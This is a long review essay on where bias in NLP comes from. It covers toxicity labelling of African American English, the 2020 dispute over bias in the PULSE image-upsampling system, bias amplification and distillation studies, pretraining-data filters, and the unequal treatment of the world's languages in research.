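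Language ideology, such as the recruiters' distaste for the habitual "be", could have influenced both the ratings and the instructions. The workers' answers are weak evidence of this. When they saw only the tweet, workers said that it could offend somebody in 42.5% of answers, but that it offended them personally in only 26.9%. Many were apparently reporting what they took to be other people's standards, and information about the dialect significantly changed only their answers about whether a tweet could offend somebody. An annotator can therefore pass on a prejudice without sharing it. Sap and colleagues interpret the gap more cautiously, as a sign that people know offence is subjective.

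### Repairs that leave the annotators alone

Some researchers doubted that better labels would be enough. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model could link African American English with abuse even if every label were correct, much as Dixon and colleagues' classifier had done with the word "gay". It proposes adversarial training, which penalises the model for keeping information that reveals the dialect.

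In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou and colleagues found that existing methods for debiasing the model or training process had only limited success. They then tried correcting the labels automatically. As *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes, they gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of tweets converted from African American English to white-aligned English and had it convert others. They used the converted tweets to help decide which of the original labels to change. Classifiers trained on the corrected labels associated the dialect less with toxicity, and they concluded that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels.

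Their comparison comes closest to separating the effect of the labels from that of the training method, and it suggests that the labels cause the bias. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because changing the labels on tweets in African American English from "toxic" to "harmless" will make a classifier trained on them associate the dialect less with toxicity whether or not the old labels were wrong. To show that the new labels are better, the researchers would have to compare them with the judgements of people who speak the dialect. The method also treats white-aligned English as the neutral version of a sentence, an assumption that resembles a language ideology.

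### Grammar or swear words

A classifier that reacts to the grammar of African American English could flag almost anything a speaker of the dialect writes, whereas one that reacts to a few swear words can be taught how people use those words. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, found that swear words affected the classifiers, but that the classifiers behaved similarly whichever grammatical features of African American English the tweets contained. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swear words, but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words.

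The reclaimed slur does not fully explain the correlation between African American English and toxicity labels. When Sap and colleagues removed tweets containing it from the 2018 collection, the dialect's correlation with the label "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but its correlation with "abusive", a far more common label, rose slightly from 0.36 to 0.38.

The best evidence that grammar affects toxicity ratings comes from newer systems. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both African American English and standard American English. The two versions of each message had the same content but differed in features such as the habitual "be", double negatives and "gon'" for the future. He then had 19 general-purpose language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, label each message as toxic or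 not. Eighteen of them labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was nine percentage points.

Because Törnberg kept the content fixed, his experiment separates dialect from topic, which the studies of real tweets could not do. His findings do not necessarily contradict those of Harris and colleagues, who tested older classifiers on real tweets. Running Törnberg's pairs through those classifiers would show whether grammar has become more important or whether its effect was hard to detect in the real tweets. His experiment also used only twenty messages, and it tested a general-purpose model answering a yes-or-no question rather than a platform's moderation system.

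### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Audits of deployed moderation systems more often cover related problems than African American English itself. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial services both flagged too much and missed too much when posts concerned social groups. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four systems made for moderation on posts containing any of three slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Members of those communities had labelled the posts. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about how well it handled reclaimed uses.

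Chance and Chang also ran an experiment similar to Sap and colleagues' experiment with human raters. They added explicit definitions to the instructions of the systems that accept a written policy, which changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The human raters in Sap and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, became noticeably more lenient when they were given information about the dialect. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but better instructions may help less now that platforms are replacing tools such as Perspective, which is being phased out, with language models.

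Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, think the underlying mistake is to recognise harm by a message's vocabulary instead of by what the message does. They note that English has more data than any other language, so if classifiers misread a dialect of English, a shortage of data cannot be the whole problem. Their experiment supports part of this argument. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. But they compared languages, not dialects of English, and did not test whether judging messages by what they do would work better.

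One of their examples suggests that data still matter. In an earlier test by Röttger and colleagues, four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts with reclaimed slurs, but almost all posts with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues explain that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but little harmless use of the slurs. This is essentially the diagnosis Dixon and colleagues made in 2017, and it suggests the same remedy.

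### Explanations that still need separating

None of these studies tried that remedy on African American English by adding many harmless posts in the dialect, labeled by people who speak it. Comparing a classifier trained with these added posts to one trained on the old posts with corrected labels would show how much of the problem comes from how researchers collected the tweets and how much from how annotators judged them. Both explanations currently fit the high false alarm rates.

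Sap and colleagues also did not separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of the instructions. To do so, they would have needed another group of workers who saw the dialect label without the remark about harmless words. To separate the effect of instructions from that of beliefs, researchers could measure annotators' beliefs and then assign the instructions at random. If clear instructions made prejudiced and unprejudiced annotators agree, it would make sense to spend money on the annotation forms; otherwise, the choice of annotators would matter more.

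Language ideology is the hardest explanation to test, because no one can randomly assign a society's beliefs about speech. Those beliefs could also influence which words researchers search for, what they write in the instructions and how annotators respond, so evidence for any of those causes would not rule out language ideology.

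## The 2020 dispute over whether bias comes from data alone

The best-known argument about whether bias comes from data alone took place on Twitter in June 2020. It concerned a system that processes photographs, but NLP researchers joined in because attributing bias to data was also common in their field, and some of them had published evidence against that explanation.

### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

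*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) described a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many different faces look the same once they are blurry enough, so the program cannot recover the original. Instead, it uses a generator, a neural network that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces. The program adjusts the numbers until the generated face, when shrunk to the size of the input, matches the input. On 20 June, a Twitter user posted an example in which the program had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man.

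Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the generator had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* gives both statements.

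In a thread of 17 tweets, which Andrey Kurenkov quotes in The Gradient, LeCun then clarified that he had not meant that data were the only cause. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and how people deploy it. But he wrote that in this specific system "the bias clearly comes from the data".

LeCun's case is stronger than his first tweet suggests. Engineers used to design by hand the features a system looked for, and their designs could favour some groups. Deep learning systems learn features from raw input, so LeCun argued that choosing one general-purpose architecture over another would not in itself favour anyone. On this view, data is the main source of bias, and developers can address it by showing the network each category equally often during training. His remark about Senegal is also a testable prediction,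 which most of the explanations quoted in the 2022 sample did not offer.

Gebru's argument is clearer in a tutorial she had given that month at a computer vision conference than in her short tweets. She said many people now understood the need for diverse datasets, but their understanding had stopped there. According to VentureBeat, she urged researchers to consider how pervasively people use the technology to marginalise groups, and told them that "fairness is about society as well". On this view, a face recognition system that worked equally well for everybody could still help the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, and more training photographs would not change that.

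LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why a program had produced a particular picture, while Gebru objected to treating that kind of explanation as an account of the harm. They also disagreed about responsibility. LeCun thought engineers needed to worry about bias more than researchers did, because it does more damage in a product than in a paper. David Ha of Google replied that telling engineers to retrain on better data was unhelpful while researchers measured progress on biased data. LeCun later apologised for how he had communicated, and left Twitter at the end of the following week.

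Two of the replies came from NLP researchers. Yoav Goldberg wrote that systems can amplify a small bias in their data, and Dirk Hovy pointed to his survey with Shah and Schwartz, which describes data as only one of several sources of bias.

### Retraining on balanced photographs

During the dispute, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper. They had tried searching a different region of the generator's output and starting from many more random points, but neither made a difference. They concluded that the bias came mostly from the generator, and cited a study in which 72.6% of the generator's faces were white. They also suspected that this type of generator, which does not have to reproduce the full variety of its training pictures, had worsened the imbalance in the data.

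Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, found that GANs largely preserve the racial composition of their training data, which supports LeCun's view. But a common technique for improving the images a trained GAN produces exaggerated the racial imbalance.

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, came closest to running LeCun's experiment. They trained several sharpening methods on a collection balanced across seven racial categories, and again on a subset in which more than 80% of the faces were labeled "White". They then gave the methods images too blurred to contain any information about race and measured how far the results were from an even mix, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 6 (every face in one category).

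| Method | Mostly white training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 5.67 | 2.43 |
| Posterior Sampling | 2.85 | 0.24 |
| DDRM | 5.20 | 0.08 |

The data mattered a great deal, as LeCun had said, although the balanced collection was also more than four times as large, which may explain some of the improvement. Even with balanced data, PULSE's output was uneven. It no longer produced any white faces, and a classifier labelled nearly all of its faces Southeast Asian or Latino. The method mattered too, since Posterior Sampling had a much lower score than PULSE with the same skewed data.

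### How avoiding errors can exaggerate a majority

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker called it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. She argued that some model designs do more harm than others, and that changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, fixing the data requires knowing in advance which attributes matter and having reliable labels for them. The PULSE case illustrates the difficulty, because the standard collections of face photographs have no race labels.

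A simple example shows how a design choice can add to a skew. Suppose a program has to caption pictures of people with "man" or "woman". In 1,000 of the pictures, nothing visible settles the question, and 700 of these show women. If the program writes "woman" with probability $q$, its expected error rate on them is

$$0.3q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

The error rate is lowest when $q = 1$. A program that always writes "woman" makes 300 mistakes, while one that copies the proportion in the data, with $q = 0.7$, makes about 420. The more accurate program therefore writes "woman" for 100% of the pictures, although only 70% show women. If we add another 1,000 pictures in which the answer is obvious, and 70% of those also show women, 85% of all the captions will say "woman".

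The skew in the data and the rule for choosing an answer are both causes here. If half the unclear pictures showed women, there would be no majority for the rule to exaggerate, so LeCun's remedy of balancing the data would work. Choosing answers in proportion to the evidence would also remove the extra 15 points, but would cause more mistakes.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, observed this trade-off with animals. They trained one generator on pictures that were 80% dogs and 20% cats, then used it to sharpen blurred pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats. PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs and only 10 dogs into cats, so cats made up about 5% of its output. Posterior Sampling, which picks at random among the possible originals, giving likelier ones a greater chance, turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. Its output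 was 18% cats, close to the true 20%, but it made 129 mistakes to PULSE's 111. It still got more than half of the cats wrong, so nearly correct proportions overall did not mean equal treatment of individuals.

### Amplification in tasks that combine images and language

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, had already measured this effect in programs that describe pictures in words. One program named the activity in a picture and who was doing it, and another listed the objects and the gender of the person. For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$, they defined the bias score as a share of the counts $c$:

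$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Amplification is the score in the program's predictions minus the score in the training data, averaged over the pairs that already leaned towards one gender. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% in the predictions. The average amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities and 0.036 across 66 objects. It was larger where the training data were very skewed, but fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

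To reduce the amplification, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions so that the share of men in each activity would stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. On the test pictures, amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the adjustment aimed to match the training data, which was itself skewed, even a perfect result would have predicted about two women for every man in pictures of cooking.

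*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examined the predictions for objects and found serious problems with the measure. Men appeared in 56% of the training pictures with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as male. But the dataset contained about two and a half times as many men as women, and men appeared with ovens less often than expected by chance. When the program associated ovens with women more strongly than the training data did, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

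The measure also could not show which prediction was wrong. The share of men in pictures with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%, which looks as if the program expected men to have keyboards. In fact it found too few keyboards in pictures of men. The error was in the gender prediction, because the program too often guessed "man" when it saw a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky therefore measured the two directions separately. For the effect of a person's gender $A$ on the predicted object $\hat{T}$, they compare

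$$\Delta = P(\hat{T}=1 \mid A=1) - P(T=1 \mid A=1)$$

and count an increase as amplification only if $A$ and $T$ occur together more often than chance would predict.

They also found a much simpler remedy. The program predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although only 71.2% showed men. Adjusting the cut-off until the overall share was right reduced the old amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001, a better result than Zhao and colleagues' correction. Most of the measured amplification for objects therefore seems to have come from a general tendency to predict the majority gender, as in the captioning example, and not from stereotypes about particular objects. This still counts against blaming only the data, since the cut-off is a design choice. But the old score lets increases and decreases cancel out, so it can be near zero even when the program gets some objects wrong.

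Measuring amplification is harder for a language model, because a blank in a sentence has no single correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky tested a version of BERT that chose pronouns for people in various occupations. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 relative to US employment figures, which would mean that the model *reduced* bias. The comparison most relevant to LeCun's claim is with Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text. Relative to Wikipedia, amplification was 0.037, with a margin of error of 0.031, which is only weak evidence that the model exaggerated the bias in its training text. Measurement problems also remain, since *DPA* (2024) reports that no earlier measure could distinguish increases from decreases in each direction when the dataset was balanced.

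### Distillation with the same training text

Ahn and colleagues' study of distillation is a more direct test of the data explanation, because they trained every version of the small model on the same text. They measured stereotypes with the word embedding association test, adapted to whole sentences. Versions with fewer layers tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of −0.82. When they removed the part of the training objective that makes the small model imitate the large model's predictions, the average stereotype score fell from 0.992 to 0.670, and general language ability fell slightly, from 76.7 to 75.2 on a standard benchmark.

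The results behind the average are mixed. All three tests that used people's names improved, one of them from 1.428 to 0.139, but two of the three that used pronouns got worse. Ahn and colleagues give one score per version without a margin of error, which matters because Wang and Russakovsky found that bias measures can vary greatly between training runs that are equally accurate. The large model's predictions, which the small one imitates, could arguably count as data too, since the large model learned from text. LeCun had noted that a system built on somebody else's trained model inherits that model's biases.

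Blending the training signals for paired words such as "he" and "she" during distillation lowered the average score to 0.738 and left the benchmark result at 76.7. The large model, its text and the size of the small model stayed the same, so changing the training method was enough to reduce the measured bias.

Later work makes it doubtful that distillation always increases bias. On a different benchmark, *DiFair* (2023) found that distilled models looked less biased, probably because they had become worse at predicting gendered words. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, could not trace the bias to any particular layer. However, distillation also has effects when the data is balanced. *What's Left After Distillation?* found that it significantly changed accuracy for as many as 41% of the categories in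 image datasets with equal numbers of images per category.

### Harm without a biased model

These experiments show that developers can make a system's output more or less skewed without changing the data, by changing the objective, the cut-off or the way the system chooses among possible answers. Data are therefore not the only technical cause of bias, as LeCun acknowledged in his thread, although they were probably a large part of the cause in PULSE.

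These studies do not test Gebru's claim about institutions, because they measured outputs and not what organisations did with them. Wang and Russakovsky give a reason not to infer fairness from a lack of amplification. They examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off. At realistic cut-offs, however, COMPAS wrongly classified people as high-risk at very different rates in two racial groups.

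Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, responded to the dispute in *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* with the hypothetical example of a fair system, built from unbiased data, that helps payday lenders set their interest rates. Even the system's error rates could be equal. In California, a lender can charge about $17.60 on a two-week loan of $100, which is 459% a year. Black Americans use such loans disproportionately, so a system that makes the business more profitable could hurt them more than others even if it treated all borrowers alike. To test Gebru's claim, researchers would have to follow real borrowers and compare lenders that use the same system in different ways.

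## How training text and languages are chosen

In the studies of photographs and distillation, researchers changed what a system did with its training data. Other people had already chosen the data and decided to build that kind of system. Schulz and colleagues found that papers on bias in NLP rarely name either choice as a cause. But several researchers have studied these choices directly, examining which web pages developers keep for training or which languages get working technology.

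### A list of forbidden words

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contains menus, computer code, spam and pornography along with ordinary writing, so developers filter it. The simplest filter discards an entire page if it contains any word on a blocklist, regardless of how the page uses that word.

The builders of C4, a large English corpus on which Google trained its T5 model, started with web pages from April 2019 and removed those containing any word on a blocklist. The list was originally made to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. They were on average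 more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics, though some of those pages may have been hateful, and the builders also wanted to exclude hateful text. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be discarded than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. The list mostly removed what its users wanted removed, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

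To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most probable dialect, using the model that Sap and colleagues had applied to tweets.

| Dialect assigned to the page | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

One likely reason is that the list contains the reclaimed spelling of a racial slur that Davidson and colleagues often found in black-aligned tweets. The difference comes from a rule borrowed from another product. Neither prejudiced labels nor the training method can explain it, because the pages were removed before any annotator judged them or any model learned from them.

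Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text. Some developers block web addresses instead of words. The corpus in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) relies on a list of about 3.7 million adult-site addresses that schools use to restrict internet access. A medical page that contains the word "sex" would pass this filter, but the list includes some sites where users post content, so it could still remove harmless pages.

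### What a quality classifier measures

A quality classifier gives each page a score, and developers keep the pages that score well. OpenAI used one to select web text for GPT-3. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the model's Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description. They took examples of "high-quality" text in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A random sample of Common Crawl served as the "low-quality" text. The classifier counts words and short phrases and calculates

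$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where $x_i$ records how often phrase $i$ occurs, and training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w_i$ so that the formula separates the two collections. Nobody rates the quality of a single page. A well-written page from the random sample counts as "low quality" during training because of where it came from. The rebuilt classifier identified the source correctly for about 92% of the test text, which says nothing about whether it recognises good writing.

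Gururangan and colleagues then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. For 968 of the schools, they compared the average score with facts about the school and its surroundings. Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small; doubling local home values, for instance, raised the average score by one percentage point. Together, though, the effects lead the regression to predict that a school with 2,000 students in a fully urban area, where 60% of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 13 points higher than a school with 500 students in a fully rural area, where 20% have a degree and a typical home costs $100,000.

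Together, these characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the subject of an article could matter far more. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The comparison of schools did not control for subject or style, so part of the 13 points may come from what students in different places write about. Whatever the cause, articles from the lower-scoring schools would be less likely to enter the corpus.

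The scores also didn't match other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the exam question predicted the score much better than the examiners' marks did. Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the classifier encodes a language ideology, since it treats writing that resembles Wikipedia, books and popular news as better in general. The classifier can rank rural students' writing lower even if the engineers who chose these reference texts had no opinion about those students.

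Developers still use such filters, though not always as strictly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, set its classifier's threshold extremely low to remove only noise. *EstLLM* (2026) filtered Estonian web pages with rules adapted from C4 and from Gopher, another language model project. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scored Somali pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia, and acknowledges that this method marks down news containing many Somali names.

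### How much African American English is left

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched twelve mostly English pretraining corpora for African American English, again with the dialect model built on tweets. These are some of the shares they report:

| Corpus | Documents classed as African American English |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
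| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (little filtering) | 0.18% |

C4's blocklist removed well over a third of the pages classed as African American English, but even without it such pages would have made up only about one in 900, so most of the scarcity must come from other filters or from the web itself. Deas and colleagues call the dialect underrepresented compared with US demographics. That is a demanding standard, because not all Black Americans speak the dialect and people who do may write web pages in another variety.

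The dialect model also makes many mistakes on web pages. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked texts from C4 and found features of African American English in fewer than half of those the model had flagged. The model did worst on texts to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, only 23% of which had such features. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The true shares may therefore be even lower than those in the table, unless the model also missed many genuine examples. The removal rate of 42% is uncertain too, because it may partly reflect pages about hip hop.

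Many of the genuine matches were poor examples of how people speak. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of these did not look human-written at all. Others were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell something. At least 12% of the flagged documents overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure is unreliable.

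Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, and 13 of them favoured the mainstream English associated with White Americans over African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a Wikipedia-based filter does not always disadvantage the dialect. However, the experiment counted texts as African American English if a dialect model gave them a probability of at least 80%, and annotators had found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. The filters may often have rejected lists of search terms, which a good filter should reject. The texts classed as African American English were also shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that shorter articles score lower.

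A second test avoided some of these problems by using transcripts of real conversations in the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts higher scores than lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, developers who want a model to understand the dialect would have to look for text outside the usual web archives, with the consent of the people who produced it. They might not want the model to write in the dialect, however. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English.

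### Six classes of language

Developers have plenty of English text to choose from. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages by how much material existed for building NLP systems. They measured unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia articles, and labelled datasets by counting entries in two large catalogues.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers | Material |
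|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Virtually none |
| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion | A few labelled datasets |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion | Much text, too little labelled data |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | Much text, fair amounts of labelled data |
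| 5 | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both |

A language's number of speakers does not determine its class. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The larger has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while the smaller has 5,500 articles and two entries. The classes are rough, because a language can have many Wikipedia articles but few people writing them. Egyptian Arabic, for example, has a million machine-translated pages.

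A language without data may also have grammar that developers have never had to deal with. In a database of grammatical features, Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of 1,139 feature values occurred only in languages from the three lowest classes. Amharic has nine such values, while the related language Arabic has none. When a program had to match English sentences with their translations, its error rate was 61% for Amharic and 8% for Arabic. Arabic also has far more text, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from grammar.

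### Counting speakers or counting languages

Whether language technology serves the world well depends on how one adds up the languages. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, made this choice explicit. For each language $l$, they defined the utility $u_l$ as the performance of the best reported system divided by the best possible performance. If $n_l$ is the number of speakers, the weight of the language is

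$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

and the global score is the weighted average

$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)} \cdot u_l$$

Every speaker counts equally when $\tau = 1$, and every language counts equally when $\tau = 0$, however few people speak it. Values in between are compromises between the two.

Suppose there are only two languages. Language A has 100 million speakers and a utility of 0.90, and language B has 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.10. A funder can pay to raise either A to 0.95 or B to 0.70.

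| Weighting | Score now | After improving A | After improving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By speakers ($\tau = 1$) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Compromise ($\tau = 0.5$) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| By languages ($\tau = 0$) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

If every speaker counts equally, the technology is already good and the money should go to A, but if every language counts equally, the technology is mediocre and the money should go to B. The recommendation changes at a $\tau$ of about 0.54, and measuring performance cannot determine which value of $\tau$ is right.

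Real systems also scored much higher when languages were weighted by number of speakers than when they were counted equally. For translation from English, Blasi and colleagues calculated a score of 0.25 with the first weighting and about 0.005 with the second, mainly because published results covered only 101 languages. Speech synthesis covered more than 630, but for most of them the quality was about half that of the best English system. Weighting by speakers made Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish the top priorities for further work, while counting languages equally favoured small Indigenous languages such as Warlpiri. A compromise between the two favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

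The formula treats languages as separate populations, so someone who speaks Warlpiri and English is counted twice. It also assumes that a benchmark score reflects how useful a system is, which Blasi and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. *GlobalBench* (2023) reports the scores for both extreme weightings and adds a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (performance is equal across all languages) to 1 (only one language has any support).

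### A year without English

Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, estimated that about two thirds of the research at leading NLP conferences dealt only with English, and that this share had not improved in ten years. He borrowed three remedies from climate policy. Conferences could limit the number of papers on English and let laboratories trade permits for them. They could "tax" such papers with higher fees, lower review scores or exclusion from awards. Or they could reject all such papers for one year, much as cities ban cars on certain Sundays. Søgaard thought the temporary ban might be the least bureaucratic option, but left the decision to the research community.

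He partly blames imbalanced data for systems' unequal performance across languages, but he explains the lasting imbalance by research priorities, which regulation could change. He denies that a shortage of text is the main reason for the focus on English. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, needed only 40 gigabytes of text, and he writes that at least a hundred languages have that much.

This last claim is doubtful. Søgaard supports it by estimating that each of these languages has more than two million web pages. A language with only two million would need an average of 20 kilobytes of text per page to reach 40 gigabytes, which is several times the average in C4. Many of the hundred languages could still have enough text for useful research, but they might not have enough to match even GPT-2's training data.

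Søgaard discusses several objections to a ban. Researchers could evade it by machine-translating English datasets, but he expects that many would use or create native ones because the community knows the weaknesses of translated data. Students might suffer more than professors because they have less time to change direction, but he thinks most would adapt and suggests giving each institution a small allowance for English papers if necessary. Others might object that conferences should not tell researchers what to study. He replies that ethics guidelines already limit what conferences accept.

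Søgaard responds to the argument that research on English will eventually benefit everyone by pointing out that early advantages can grow. He simulated a product whose first 55 users included only five from a minority group, and assumed that new users would join in proportion to how well the product worked for their group. The performance gap between the groups widened over time. Because the simulation relied on this assumption and on artificial data, it shows that early advantages can grow in this way, but not that they have done so in NLP.

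A literal ban on English would also block research on African American English, including most of the work on toxicity detection. Researchers could switch to German or Chinese, which already have plenty of data, without helping speakers of neglected languages. Rejecting English papers from conferences would not stop companies from developing English products. A more targeted rule could avoid the first two problems. Students in the ethics course described in *Practising responsibility* (2025) discussed a quota on English papers and a requirement to test languages with varied traits.

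### Text, money, prestige and history

A simple explanation for the gap is that English has more text. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), languages such as Urdu, Italian and Tagalog have between a hundredth and a thousandth as much data. More data attract more researchers, who then create more data. The shortage is a real obstacle for languages in class 0, which have almost no text to train on, but it is less convincing as the original cause of the gap for languages with many speakers. Blasi and colleagues counted two studies of translation between English and Bengali, which has 233 million speakers who do not know English, and 24 for Romanian, which has 17 million. Romanian has more translated text, but that supply depends partly on institutions such as the European Union, which translates its documents into Romanian.

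Market size has better statistical support. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of NLP papers mentioning that language better than the number of speakers did. They estimated economic output from population shares, assigning 1.3% of Mexico's GDP to Nahuatl, for example, because Nahuatl speakers make up 1.3% of Mexico's population. This method assumes that a language's speakers are as rich as other people in their country, which probably overstates the wealth of many minorities.

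The finding cannot separate the effect of market size from that of research funding, because a rich country has both more customers for companies and more money for universities, computers and datasets. Other evidence for the role of funding is mostly indirect. *The State of Multilingual AI* reports only a slight rise in the number of authors from African universities, who barely appeared in Field and colleagues' figures for 2018. The corpus described in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) includes text in South African languages collected by a national initiative, so public programmes can supply data where the market does not. Large sums are not always necessary. Volunteers and linguists pooled their expertise to produce data on word forms and sentence structure, and by 2021 researchers had tested systems on word forms in about 140 languages and on sentence structure in about 90. The established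 benchmarks for question answering covered only 17 languages, although people use question answering far more directly.

Academic rewards may also steer researchers towards English. *Square One Bias in NLP* (2022) examined 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 ACL conference and found that almost 70% tested their methods only on English. Seven of eight papers that had recently received the association's award for lasting influence also tested only on English. Blasi and colleagues (2021) found that the number of languages in a paper did not predict its citations, although Søgaard cites their analysis as evidence that papers on other languages receive fewer citations. Their finding still suggests a weak incentive to stay with English, because testing more languages takes more work and brings no extra recognition.

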